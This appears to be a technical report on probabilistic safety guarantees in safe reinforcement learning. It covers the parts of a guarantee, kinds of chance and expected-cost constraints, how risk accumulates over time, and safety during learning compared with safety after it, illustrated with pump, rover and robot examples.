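# Probabilistic safety guarantees for agents that explore while they learn

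## Why exploring is risky, and what a safety guarantee consists of

Safe exploration means trying unfamiliar actions in order to learn while meeting a stated safety requirement. The problem arises wherever a machine improves by acting and observing the results, such as a robot arm that learns to grip, a controller that tunes a chemical plant, or a rover that picks its own route over unsurveyed ground. Such a machine must take some actions whose effects no one has seen, so its makers can rarely promise that it will do no harm. They can sometimes offer a probabilistic safety guarantee, a mathematical statement that the chance of harm is at most a given value as long as certain assumptions hold.

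### How an agent learns by trial

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with such machines. An *agent* acts on an *environment*, which at each time step is in some *state*, such as the position and speed of a helicopter. The agent chooses an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*, that scores the result. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, and possibly on chance, this setup is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states, actions and rewards. In many tasks the trajectory ends and the agent starts again, as when a helicopter lands and takes off again. Each such run is an *episode*.

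The agent's goal is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward. If it had a complete table of how states follow actions and what reward each step gives, it could compute that policy without acting. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that agents usually lack such a table and have to collect the data by acting. At each step, the agent then has to choose between an action that has worked well before and one it might learn something from.

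The simplest way to explore is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random one otherwise. In Murphy's example, an agent with two actions chooses at random one time in ten, so it picks the worse-looking action 5% of the time. It does this whether the estimated rewards are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9, so it tries a disastrous action as often as a slightly disappointing one. Other methods weight each action by its estimated reward, which helps only where the estimates are reasonably accurate, or add a bonus for rarely tried actions, which steers the agent towards the actions it has the least data on.

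None of this matters much in a video game. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) contrasts the few points that an agent can lose in an Atari game with a robot helicopter that flies into the ground. Designers often prevent such crashes by hard-coding an override, such as a rule that spins up the propellers whenever the helicopter gets too low. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is probably not the case for an agent that runs a power grid. A better learning rule would not remove the risk either, because, as *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) puts it, a reinforcement learning algorithm must choose inputs with unpredictable consequences to learn about them.

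Safe exploration became its own research problem when people tried to take learning agents out of simulators. Much of the earlier theory assumed *ergodicity*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can eventually undo every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems would break long before the agent had finished exploring. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, also warned that trial and error can damage the learning system itself. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) found that much of the field still relied on ergodicity. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still call safe exploration a fundamental challenge.

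### A pump with an unknown margin

The running example is a controller for a pump in a waterworks. It picks a setting x between 0 and 100, and its reward is the amount of water moved, which increases with x. Each setting also leaves a pressure margin f(x), which is the pressure the pipes can bear minus the pressure the pump puts on them. The controller must keep f(x) ≥ h, where h is a limit the engineers chose in advance.

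The controller does not know the function f. It can only learn a little about f at one setting at a time, by choosing that setting and reading a slightly noisy gauge. Operators have run the pump at settings up to 30 for years without trouble, and these settings form the controller's *safe starting set*. Running the pump at 60 might double the flow or burst a pipe.

The pump so far hardly has a state, because its margin depends only on the current setting and the controller can switch directly from any setting to any other. A rover, however, has to cross other ground to reach a given patch, and it may not be able to get back.

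### Randomness and ignorance

The controller is uncertain for two reasons. The gauge readings vary randomly from one second to the next, which is *aleatoric* uncertainty, and the controller has not learned the shape of f, which is *epistemic* uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with a vocabulary question. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as whether a coin will land heads or tails, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also quote the example of a weather forecaster who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or very unsure about an estimate of 20% because she has little data.

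The difference affects what a safety probability can mean. In the example, f does not change, so setting 60 either always keeps the margin or never does. "Setting 60 is safe with probability 95%" must therefore describe either somebody's evidence or the track record of the method that produced the figure, not how often the pipes burst at 60. Spreading the risk over ten identical waterworks would not help, because all ten would hold or all ten would burst.

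Whether uncertainty counts as randomness or ignorance depends on the model someone uses. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the same coin as an example. A person who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so what had counted as randomness would now count as ignorance. Likewise, the jitter on the gauge might follow the switching of a nearby motor, and an engineer who logs the motor could subtract most of the jitter.

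Textbooks often define ignorance as the uncertainty that more data removes. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that whether more data removes it depends on where the data come from. In one example, a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a learner can take measurements at two places, A and B. A measurement at A is a fair coin flip regardless of the bit, while a measurement at B equals the bit. A million readings at A therefore teach the learner nothing about the bit, but a single reading at B reveals it. Young also considers the case where measurements at B are somewhat noisy and only a small share η of the readings are taken there. In that case, n readings reveal almost nothing about the bit unless η is at least about 1/n.

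Years of readings at setting 30 are therefore not enough to determine the pump's margin at 60. That requires either trying 60 or assuming a connection between the two settings, such as a limit on how steeply f can fall. Young's construction deliberately omits any such connection, but real pipes usually have one. Methods that certify untried settings depend on it when they compute a confidence set, the collection of functions that the data have not yet ruled out.

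### The five parts of a guarantee

A guarantee consists of an event, its probability, the source of chance that the probability refers to, a period, and a set of premises, which are the assumptions the conclusion depends on. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, prove a theorem simple enough to illustrate these parts. Their motivating example is a rover on Mars. Each cell s of its map has an unknown safety value g(s), which the rover measures with noise when it visits the cell. The rover must stay in cells where g(s) ≥ h. This requirement has the same form as the pump's, with terrain in place of pressure. They prove that if the rover follows their algorithm, then with probability at least 1 − δ, g(s_t) ≥ h for all t ≥ 0.

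The event is that every cell on the rover's path is safe. The period is the whole run, which starts at the first step and has no end, so it includes all of the learning. The probability is 1 − δ. The terrain stays the same and the rover moves exactly as commanded, so measurement noise is the only source of chance. If δ is 0.01 and someone repeated the mission 1,000 times over the same ground with fresh noise, we would expect at most about ten of those missions to include an unsafe step. The number 1 − δ is therefore a *confidence level*, the chance, over the data the agent happens to collect, that the guarantee is correct. It is a different kind of quantity from a *violation probability* ε, the chance that the agent breaks the safety requirement over a stated period, even when a theorem lets a reader turn one into a bound on the other.

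Murali and colleagues number four of their premises:

- The measurement noise averages zero and has tails no heavier than those of a bell curve of known width.
- The rover starts in cells that someone already knows to be safe.
- The functions have a known Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much they can change per unit of distance.
- The smoothing function inside the estimator has a certain shape.

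Besides its numbered assumptions, the problem statement assumes that the map has finitely many cells, that the safety value of a cell never changes, and that the rover knows in advance where each action will take it. I would expect a real rover to violate the last of these on loose sand, where wheels slip.

Other work specifies the same five parts of a guarantee very differently, including the event. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that the literature uses "safe" to mean four things: consistent performance, respect for constraints, an objective that matches what people want, and openness to human intervention. The guarantees here concern constraints, which differ in the consequences of violating them. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, contrast an office that warms to 26 °C instead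 of 23 °C, and can cool down again, with an aircraft that crashes.

Moldovan and Abbeel chose as their event that the agent can still get home whenever someone recalls it, and they show that the exact wording matters. For example, an agent might be in one of two equally likely worlds, without being able to tell which. The way back from a certain state follows an upper route in one world and a lower route in the other. A way back certainly exists, but no single plan works in both worlds. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require one return plan that succeeds with the stated probability. That probability averages over both randomness and the agent's ignorance. A level of 99% could describe a helicopter that fails to return from one flight in a hundred, or one that the agent thinks has a 99% chance of always returning and a 1% chance of never returning.

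Averages can also hide differences between cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a patient wants to know how reliable a test is for her, and that its reliability over all patients is of little use to her. The standard definition of the field leaves open the period that safety must cover. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) ask for safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so a method can meet the definition even if it is safe only during deployment and not while the agent learns.

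### "The robot is 99% safe"

A vendor who uses this sentence about a warehouse robot has given one of the five parts. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 movements in an eight-hour day. The vendor might mean any of the following five things by the same number.

| Meaning | What the 99% ranges over | Period | What the buyer should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each movement carries a 1% chance of hitting someone | Randomness in a single movement | One movement | About ten collisions a day |
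| Each day carries a 1% chance of at least one collision | Randomness over a day | One day | An 8% chance of a working year (250 days) without a collision, if days are independent |
| The robot spends 99% of its time outside the area where people walk | Time; chance need not come into it | The long run | Nearly five minutes a day inside that area |
| Of every 100 robots sold, 99 never hit anyone | The draw of a robot from the production line | The robot's working life | One buyer in 100 owns a robot that may hit people daily |
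| A test procedure certified "no collisions, ever", and it certifies wrongly at most 1% of the time | The test data that the engineers happened to collect | The robot's working life | Probably no collisions; if the certificate is wrong, no limit on their number |

The vendor has named no premises under any of these readings.

People do misread probabilities in this way. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that rain follows three out of ten days like today. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose that answer, but in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens the most common answer was that it will rain 30% of the time. Gigerenzer and colleagues blame forecasters for not saying which class of events the number refers to. The confusion is nearly harmless for rain, where the average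 chance at which people would take an umbrella stayed between 50% and 56% under all three interpretations offered, but the readings in the table are much further apart.

### Honest guarantees

In this report, a guarantee is *honest* if it states all five parts and rests only on premises that someone can check or defend before the agent acts. This is not a standard term in the field.

The rover theorem states its parts clearly, so whether it gives an honest guarantee for a particular rover depends on the premises. A programmer can check the shape of the smoothing function by reading the code, and a survey can check the starting cells. Laboratory tests can provide some evidence that the sensor noise is well behaved, but no finite test excludes rare large errors, so ruling them out requires an argument based on how the sensor works. The constant L is harder to check. Murali and colleagues suggest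 that engineers can estimate it from data more intuitively than the corresponding quantity in rival methods, which seems fair. But the slopes a rover has measured show only that L is at least as large as the steepest of them, and there may be a cliff where the rover has not been. Defending a value of L therefore requires outside knowledge, perhaps from geology or orbital images.

The definition includes the words "before the agent acts" because some premises are found to be false only after an accident, such as a burst pipe. An honest guarantee may still be weak, and it may still fail, since people can defend a premise in good faith and be wrong. The word "defend" also leaves room for dispute about who has to be persuaded and how much evidence is needed, and I do not see how to remove that dispute by changing the definition.

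### What puts the premises under pressure

*Misspecification* means that the truth lies outside the class of models the agent assumes. The pump's controller may assume that f changes gently, when the pipes actually resonate in a narrow band around setting 47 and the margin collapses there. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats misspecification as the normal case, since nature is often more complicated than the assumed class of models.

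*Nonstationarity* is change over time in the environment's dynamics, costs or safety limits. Pipes corrode, for example, so last spring's readings overstate today's safety margin. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) observes that most safe learning methods assume a stationary environment and constraints known in advance, and that a fixed constraint can become unsafe or needlessly strict as conditions change. The paper proposes forecasting the next conditions from past ones, and tests this on simulated driving. The method assumes that the changes follow a predictable pattern.

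*Learned dynamics* are a model, estimated from data, of how the state responds to actions. The simple pump needs none. But if a sudden change of setting sends a pressure wave down the pipe, the margin depends on what the pump did a few seconds earlier, and the controller has to predict the wave before it can judge whether a setting is safe. Searching over every plausible model is intractable, so Vignola and colleagues draw a finite number of candidate models and require the plan to be safe in all of them. Their guarantee holds under regularity conditions on the system. It also has to account for the fact that a controller with a poor model of the wave will misjudge which experiments it can safely run to improve that model, a difficulty the simple pump does not have.

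## What a safety probability is a probability of

So far the pump's pressure margin has depended only on its setting, so each setting was either always safe or never safe. Real pressure also jumps at random as customers open and close their taps. The same setting is then safe in most minutes and unsafe in a few, and even a controller that knows the pipes perfectly runs some risk. The engineers must decide which risk to limit, and the usual ways of writing that limit allow very different behaviour.

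### Five kinds of safety constraint

Suppose an episode lasts T steps. Let I_t be 1 if the safety requirement fails at step t and 0 if it holds, so N = I_1 + … + I_T is the number of violating steps. Designers may also assign a cost to each step, such as the size of an overload, and C is the episode's total cost. P is a probability and E is an average, both over many episodes under the same policy.

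| Constraint | Formula | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | The average cost of an episode |
| Per-step chance | P(I_t = 1) ≤ ε_step for every t | The chance of a violation at any one step |
| Joint chance | P(N ≥ 1) ≤ ε | The chance that an episode contains any violation |
| Conditional value at risk | CVaR_β(C) ≤ d | The average cost of the worst share β of episodes |
| Certain safety | P(N ≥ 1) = 0 | Any violation at all |

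A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) uses the expected-cost constraint, so the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost under a budget d. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the constraint's popularity to its form. Expected cost is a sum over steps, like expected reward, so a weighted combination of the two is another reward and the standard algorithms still work. Their survey lists seven formulations because it also separates fixed limits from limits that change over time, such as a speed limit along a road.

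Some authors use "joint chance constraint" for several requirements at a single step, and others use it for a whole mission. Wang and Gros (2022) therefore avoid the term in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*. In this report, it always covers the whole trajectory.

The *value at risk* is the cost at which the worst share β of episodes begins, and the conditional value at risk is the average cost within that share. A joint chance constraint on cost, P(C > d) ≤ ε, is the same as requiring the value at risk for the worst share ε to be at most d, so it does not limit how high the cost can go in those episodes. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) develops learning algorithms for both chance constraints and limits on conditional value at risk. The subscript α can also mislead,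 because its meaning varies between papers. It is the share of bad cases, say 1%, in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), but the confidence level, say 99%, in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

Certain safety is the strictest of the five, and often no policy can achieve it. Wang and Gros point out that it may be impossible when disturbances have no upper limit, and that even when disturbances are limited, requiring it can make a controller extremely cautious.

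### How risk adds up over time

If a pump keeps its safety margin with probability 0.999 in each minute, and the minutes are independent, the probability that it keeps the margin for 1,000 minutes (less than 17 hours) is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. Nearly two in three runs of that length would include a violation.

Without independence between steps, the per-step probability of a violation hardly restricts the probability of a violation during the whole run. Suppose each run lasts 1,000 minutes, with one step per minute. If one run in 1,000 has a violation in every minute and the others have none, the risk is 0.001 both for each minute and for the whole run. If every run instead has a violation in exactly one minute, chosen uniformly at random, the risk for each minute is still 0.001, but the probability of a violation during the run is 1.

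The *union bound*, also known as Boole's inequality, covers every case between these two. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances:

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ P(I_1 = 1) + … + P(I_T = 1).

A 1,000-minute run is therefore at least 99% likely to be safe if the risk in each minute is at most 0.01/1,000, or 0.00001. This limit is almost exactly right if the minutes are independent, but far too strict if violations come in long bursts. Suppose a loss of pressure margin always lasts 100 minutes. A per-minute risk of 0.00001 allows an average of 0.01 violating minutes per run, which means at most one bad run in 10,000, although the engineers would have accepted one in 100.

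The union bound is loose here because it counts the same burst 100 times. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) avoids this by counting only the first violation in each trajectory. A trajectory can have only one first violation, so the probabilities that it happens at step 1, step 2 and so on add up exactly to the joint violation probability. The method is for tasks with no fixed end. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, note that under mild assumptions the chance of staying safe forever is zero, which is why controllers for such tasks usually have per-step limits instead. A controller can meet a joint constraint on an endless task only if the risk falls fast enough over time for the first-violation probabilities to sum to at most ε.

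### What an average leaves out

Suppose two policies each average 0.1 violating steps per episode. The first has one violation in 10% of its episodes, and the second has ten violations in 1% of its episodes. An expected-cost constraint is equally strict on both. A constraint on the joint violation probability, the chance that an episode contains any violation, favours the second policy, for which it is 1% rather than 10%. A limit on conditional value at risk over the worst 1% of episodes favours the first, which averages one violation in those episodes while the second averages ten. The right choice of constraint depends on how the harm arises. If a single violation bursts a pipe, engineers should care about the number of episodes with a violation. If each violation adds some metal fatigue, ten in one episode may be much worse than one.

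Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, make the more basic objection that a policy can satisfy an expected-cost constraint while violating safety in every trajectory. For example, a limit of one violating step per episode on average would allow a car to collide once on every drive.

A strict enough budget does rule this out. N is a whole number, so it is at least 1 whenever any violation occurs, and therefore

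P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

This is a case of *Markov's inequality*. If E[N] ≤ ε, the joint violation probability is at most ε. A limit of 0.1 expected violations guarantees that at most 10% of episodes contain a violation, while a limit of 1 or more guarantees nothing. For general costs, Markov's inequality gives P(C > d) ≤ E[C]/d, so a designer who wants P(C > d) ≤ ε can require E[C] ≤ εd. The inequality applies only to nonnegative costs, and to limit violations through E[C] ≤ ε, the designer must assign a cost of at least 1 to every violating step.

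The penalty for a violation must also have the same weight at every step. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies the penalty at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later violations count for less. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) calculate how this weakens the guarantee in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a designer wants a joint violation probability of at most ε and spreads this allowance evenly over the steps, but discounts both the violations and the allowance. The constraint then guarantees only that the probability is at most εκ, where κ is the average of γ^(−t) over the episode. Their humanoid robot runs for 500 steps per episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, κ would be about 30, so a nominal limit of 1% would guarantee only 30%. Dividing the allowance by κ restores the original guarantee but makes the constraint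 stricter.

A limit on the expected count also rules out some policies that meet the joint constraint, since a policy with rare but long bursts can have a high count. Chen and colleagues bound the loss. Let R_joint be the best reward under the joint constraint and R_count the best under the strict limit on the count. If the agent can represent every possible policy, then

R_count ≤ R_joint ≤ R_count + λε.

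Here λ is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the count constraint is relaxed to require a smaller share of safe steps. When λ is small, little reward is lost. The gap tends to shrink as ε approaches zero, but λ depends on ε and may grow.

Their experiments support the joint constraint. In a simulated moon landing, the lander had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout, with a target of 95% safe landings. A lander with no constraint was safe 84.3% of the time and one with a cumulative constraint 89.0%, while two versions of their method reached 93.3% and 95.3%. The comparison should not count against Markov's inequality, because a policy that met the strict count limit would have been safe in at least 95% of landings. The 89.0% must come from a looser limit or from training that missed its target.

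Mestres and colleagues, by contrast, found that learning tended to stall when they trained directly on whether the whole episode was safe, possibly because a ten-second episode yields only a single yes or no. They therefore used a smoothed cost at each step to train a humanoid to walk, crawl and squat and a small drone to dodge obstacles. The humanoid broke its limits on height and posture much less often than one trained without constraints. But the training did not meet some of the conditions of their theorem, including the number of trial runs per update, so the low violation rates are evidence about these robots, but the theorem does not guarantee them.

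### Why joint constraints are hard to plan for

The standard way to compute a good policy is *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the end of the episode. The value of a state is the reward of the best action now plus the average value of the state that follows. This works because total reward is a sum, so the best action in a state does not depend on how the agent got there.

A joint constraint counts a trajectory as safe only if every step is safe, so the trajectory's safety is a product of ones and zeros rather than a sum over steps. After one unsafe step the product is zero, and further violations make no difference to the constraint. A controller's best action in a given state can therefore depend on whether the trajectory has already failed, even if the state itself is safe. The set of policies that satisfy the constraint is also generally nonconvex, so a search may settle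 on a solution that is only locally best.

Learning methods face a related problem because they improve a policy by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes help most. The joint safety probability is easy to estimate by simulating many trajectories and counting the safe ones, but its gradient is much harder to obtain. Researchers had usually substituted the gradient of a lower bound until Peng, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the abrupt switch from safe to unsafe with a smooth curve. Chen and colleagues later derived an explicit gradient for the probability itself.

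For planning with a known model, the 2023 paper by Schmid and colleagues solves the memory problem with one extra bit, b, which starts at 1, changes to 0 at the first violation and never changes back. The average of b at the end of the episode is exactly the joint safety probability. The planner can therefore treat b as part of the state and add a bonus λ to the reward for finishing with b = 1. Raising λ makes the policy safer, so a simple search finds the smallest λ that achieves the required safety. The best policy chooses randomly, once at the start, between two fixed policies, one generally a little safer than required and the other a little less safe.

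### Tracking the remaining safety budget

One bit is enough when any violation ruins the episode. If the constraint concerns total cost, the controller has to remember how much it has already spent. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, build a planning method on this idea. They consider an agent that runs forever and whose discounted cost must satisfy

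P( Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) > d ) ≤ ε,

where c lies between 0 and 1. Discounting makes distant costs negligible, so they stop the calculation after H steps and subtract a small allowance from d for everything later. They divide the remaining budget into small units, rounding the budget down and each step's charge up. The rounded test can therefore reject a safe trajectory but can never accept an unsafe one.

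Let q(s, b, t) be the probability that the budget falls below zero by step H, for an agent in state s at step t with b units left. If the policy chooses action a there, and w_t(s, a) is the charge for that action, then

q(s, b, t) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b − w_t(s, a), t + 1).

At step H, q is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise, and a budget that falls below zero stays below zero. The recursion again works backwards one step at a time, because the pair (s, b) contains everything about the past that matters.

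In the pump example, suppose a surge occurs in 10% of minutes, independently, and each surge at a high setting uses one unit of budget. With one minute and no units left, the chance of failure, q, is 0.1. With two minutes and one unit left, failure requires a surge in both minutes, so q = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With two minutes and no units left, q = 0.19. If the limit is 5%, the controller can keep the high setting while it has a unit left and must lower it once it has none.

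All this assumes that the controller knows the surge rate. An agent that does not know the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) has to estimate them. Lu and Yi take n samples of the next state for every pair of state and action, which gives observed frequencies P̂(s, a). They then form a confidence set U(s, a), which contains every distribution p that fits the samples closely enough:

KL( P̂(s, a) ‖ p ) ≤ [ (m − 1) log(n + 1) + log(|S||A|/δ) ] / n.

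KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly p accounts for the observed frequencies. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and m is the largest number of different states that can follow any one action. The set shrinks as n grows. It also leaves room for outcomes that have not yet turned up in the samples. The worst-case version of the recursion uses the most dangerous member of the set at each step:

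q̄(s, b, t) = max over p in U(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′) · q̄(s′, b − w_t(s, a), t + 1).

If the pump's data are consistent with any surge rate up to 15%, the worst-case risk with two minutes left and one unit in hand is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, or 2.25%. That is more than double the earlier figure but still under the 5% limit.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, all the confidence sets contain the truth, so q̄ is at least q for every policy in the class simultaneously. The agent can therefore choose its policy after seeing the data. If it tested each policy separately, it would need to correct for the number of policies, which can grow exponentially with the number of states. The violation probability is thus guaranteed to be at most ε, at confidence level 1 − δ.

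Lu and Yi also calculate how much data this takes. Let ν be the acceptable loss of reward and ρ a safety margin. Up to logarithmic factors, a total of

m|S||A| · [ 1/((1 − γ)³ν²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

samples is enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy that satisfies the constraint. Its reward falls at most ν short of the best policy that would pass the rounded test with a violation probability of ε − ρ, plus any shortfall of the planner. They prove a matching lower bound: in the worst case, any learner that succeeds at least two times in three needs a constant times

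|S||A| · [ 1/((1 − γ)³ν²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

samples. For a fixed m, no method can improve on theirs by more than constants and logarithms. The first term is also the price of learning a good policy with no constraint at all. The second is the price of certainty near the limit, and halving the margin ρ quadruples it.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The learner must be able to sample every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, so the theorem suits a simulator and does not cover harm during learning. The theorem also assumes that rewards and costs are known and that a planner can solve the resulting optimisation problem. Exact planning of this kind is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case.

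Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulated power grid with 14 nodes and one battery, where the chance of excessive overload could be at most 15%. For comparison they ran a CMDP method that replaces the joint constraint with a limit on an average, E[C] ≤ εd, derived from Markov's inequality. With 1,500 samples per state-action pair, their method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best policy every time. With up to 10,000 samples, the CMDP method found no policy it could certify. With perfect knowledge of the grid, its best reward was only about 0.2% lower, so the main drawback of using the average on this grid was that it required much more data.

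### Spending the risk allowance

A chance constraint limits how often an agent may fail, but the agent's best policy may be to fail that often on purpose. Schmid and colleagues warned in 2023 that when every safe action scores poorly on the agent's objective, the best policy may favour actions that are likely to violate safety. In 2026, Schmid and colleagues gave an example of this that is small enough to solve by hand.

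Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. The first has cost 0 and always ends in an unsafe state. The second has cost 1 and ends safely half the time. The agent minimises its expected cost, subject to being safe with probability at least 25%. If it takes the second action with probability p, it is safe with probability p/2 and its expected cost is p. The constraint requires p ≥ 0.5, so the unique optimum is p = 0.5. Half the time, the agent therefore takes the action that is certain to fail. It could be safe with probability 50% by always taking the second action, but that would double its expected cost.

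One response is to add a penalty K for every unsafe outcome. The expected cost becomes p + K(1 − p/2). If K is above 2, this falls as p rises, so the agent always takes the costly action. But someone has to choose K, and Wang and Gros note that this is hard in practice because a high penalty can make the controller too cautious and a low one can leave the risk too high.

Schmid and colleagues propose instead to count only the cost of safe trajectories. If an aircraft crashes, the fuel it burned no longer matters, so low fuel use should not count in favour of crashing. But if the method only dropped the cost of unsafe trajectories, the agent could avoid counting a high-cost trajectory by making it unsafe. The method therefore gives each trajectory a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies both its cost and its contribution to the required safety. The optimal weight is 0 for unsafe trajectories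 and for safe ones whose cost has grown too high. Making those safe trajectories unsafe would therefore not reduce the counted cost. The planner only needs to add the cost so far to the state.

In the small example, always taking the costly action is now optimal, with 50% safety. But the old policy is still optimal too, because the new objective gives both the same value. Schmid and colleagues suggest a second optimisation to select the safest of the tied policies. As they write it, this second problem also counts each safe trajectory by its weight, so in this example both policies score 25% and remain tied. Maximising the actual share of safe trajectories would break the tie. They found no measurable ties in their larger simulations.

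Those simulations involve a wheeled robot that must, with probability at least 60%, reach a target within 15 steps without touching an obstacle. The quantity to minimize is the total speed it commands. In one layout, this total averaged 21.8 on successful trips with the ordinary formulation and 19.7 with the new one. The table gives average totals for four other layouts, over 1,000 simulated runs each.

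| Layout | Failed runs, ordinary | Failed runs, new | Successful runs, ordinary | Successful runs, new | All runs, ordinary | All runs, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 | 9.84 | 12.53 |
| Simple with a slit | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 | 9.46 | 11.39 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 | 8.47 | 10.16 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 | 5.85 | 5.93 |

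Under the ordinary formulation, failed runs had an average cost below 1 because the robot mostly stayed near its starting point and gave up. On the remaining runs, it took a long, careful route. Raising the required safety changed only how often it gave up, not the cost of successful runs. Under the new formulation, the robot always tried to reach the target and failed when a shortcut past an obstacle went wrong. The cost of successful runs fell by between 1% and 24%, while the average cost over all runs rose in every layout.

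The benefit depends on solving the new problem well. The table's figures come from dynamic programming on a fine grid. When Schmid and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on the new objective instead, its successful runs had higher costs than those of the ordinary dynamic programming policy in three of the four layouts.

The ordinary formulation is still right when violations are reversible and the savings from them are real. An owner who lets an office overheat on a few summer afternoons saves electricity, and may sensibly use the whole allowance on the hottest days, when cooling costs most. The same applies to a pump if losing the margin only sets off an alarm and the pressure soon recovers. But if losing the margin bursts the pipe, the electricity saved beforehand should not count in the controller's favour.

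## Safety while learning and safety of the finished policy

Each constraint in the previous section limits a single policy. A learning agent revises its policy after each episode, producing a series of policies, and returns one for later use when training ends. A safety claim may cover the returned policy, every policy in the series, or only a total over the series. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) attributes the difficulty of safe exploration to the strictest of these, which requires the agent to stay safe in every episode, even though it may perform poorly while it learns.

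### Four promises

Suppose training lasts K episodes and the agent runs policy π_k in episode k. Let J_k be the expected total cost of an episode under π_k, Ĵ the expected cost of the returned policy, and d the budget of the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The excess J_k − d is positive if π_k is unsafe and negative if it is under budget. The notation [x]₊ means max(x, 0).

The table shows which of four guarantees hold in two training runs, each with 1,000 episodes and a cost budget of 10. In the alternating run, the policies have expected costs of 15, 5, 15, 5 and so on, and the agent returns a policy that picks one of these 1,000 policies at random before each episode. In the run with a bad start, the first 20 policies have an expected cost of 15 and all later ones have an expected cost of 8, and the agent returns the last policy.

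| Promise | Formula | Alternating run | Bad start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe result | Ĵ ≤ d | Kept (Ĵ = 10) | Kept (Ĵ = 8) |
| Small net violation | [Σ_k (J_k − d)]₊ grows more slowly than K | Kept (0) | Kept (0) |
| Small gross violation | Σ_k [J_k − d]₊ grows more slowly than K | Broken (2,500, and rising with K) | Kept (100, however long training lasts) |
| Safe throughout | J_k ≤ d for every k | Broken in 500 episodes | Broken in 20 episodes |

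Theorems usually make these promises at a confidence level 1 − δ over the data.

Papers call the net total "soft", "weak" or "cumulative" violation and the gross total "hard" or "strong" violation. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that soft violation can be zero while hard violation grows in proportion to the number of episodes, as in the alternating run. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) points out that learning algorithms do swing between safe and unsafe policies in practice. Many of them apply a penalty weight to cost, raising it after cost exceeds the budget and lowering it when cost is under budget, so they tend to overshoot in both directions.

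The net total suits a budget that averages out, such as a monthly electricity bill. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, say it does not suit power grids, because each overload adds mechanical or thermal stress that later restraint cannot remove. They also give the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. Even a small gross total would not be enough there, since it still allows severe breaches early on.

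### A safe result and its price

Theorems about how much data an agent needs often give guarantees only for the policy returned after learning. Many of them, including Lu and Yi's, assume a *generative model*, a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action. These theorems limit the number of samples needed, but not the damage that the same experiments would do on a real pump.

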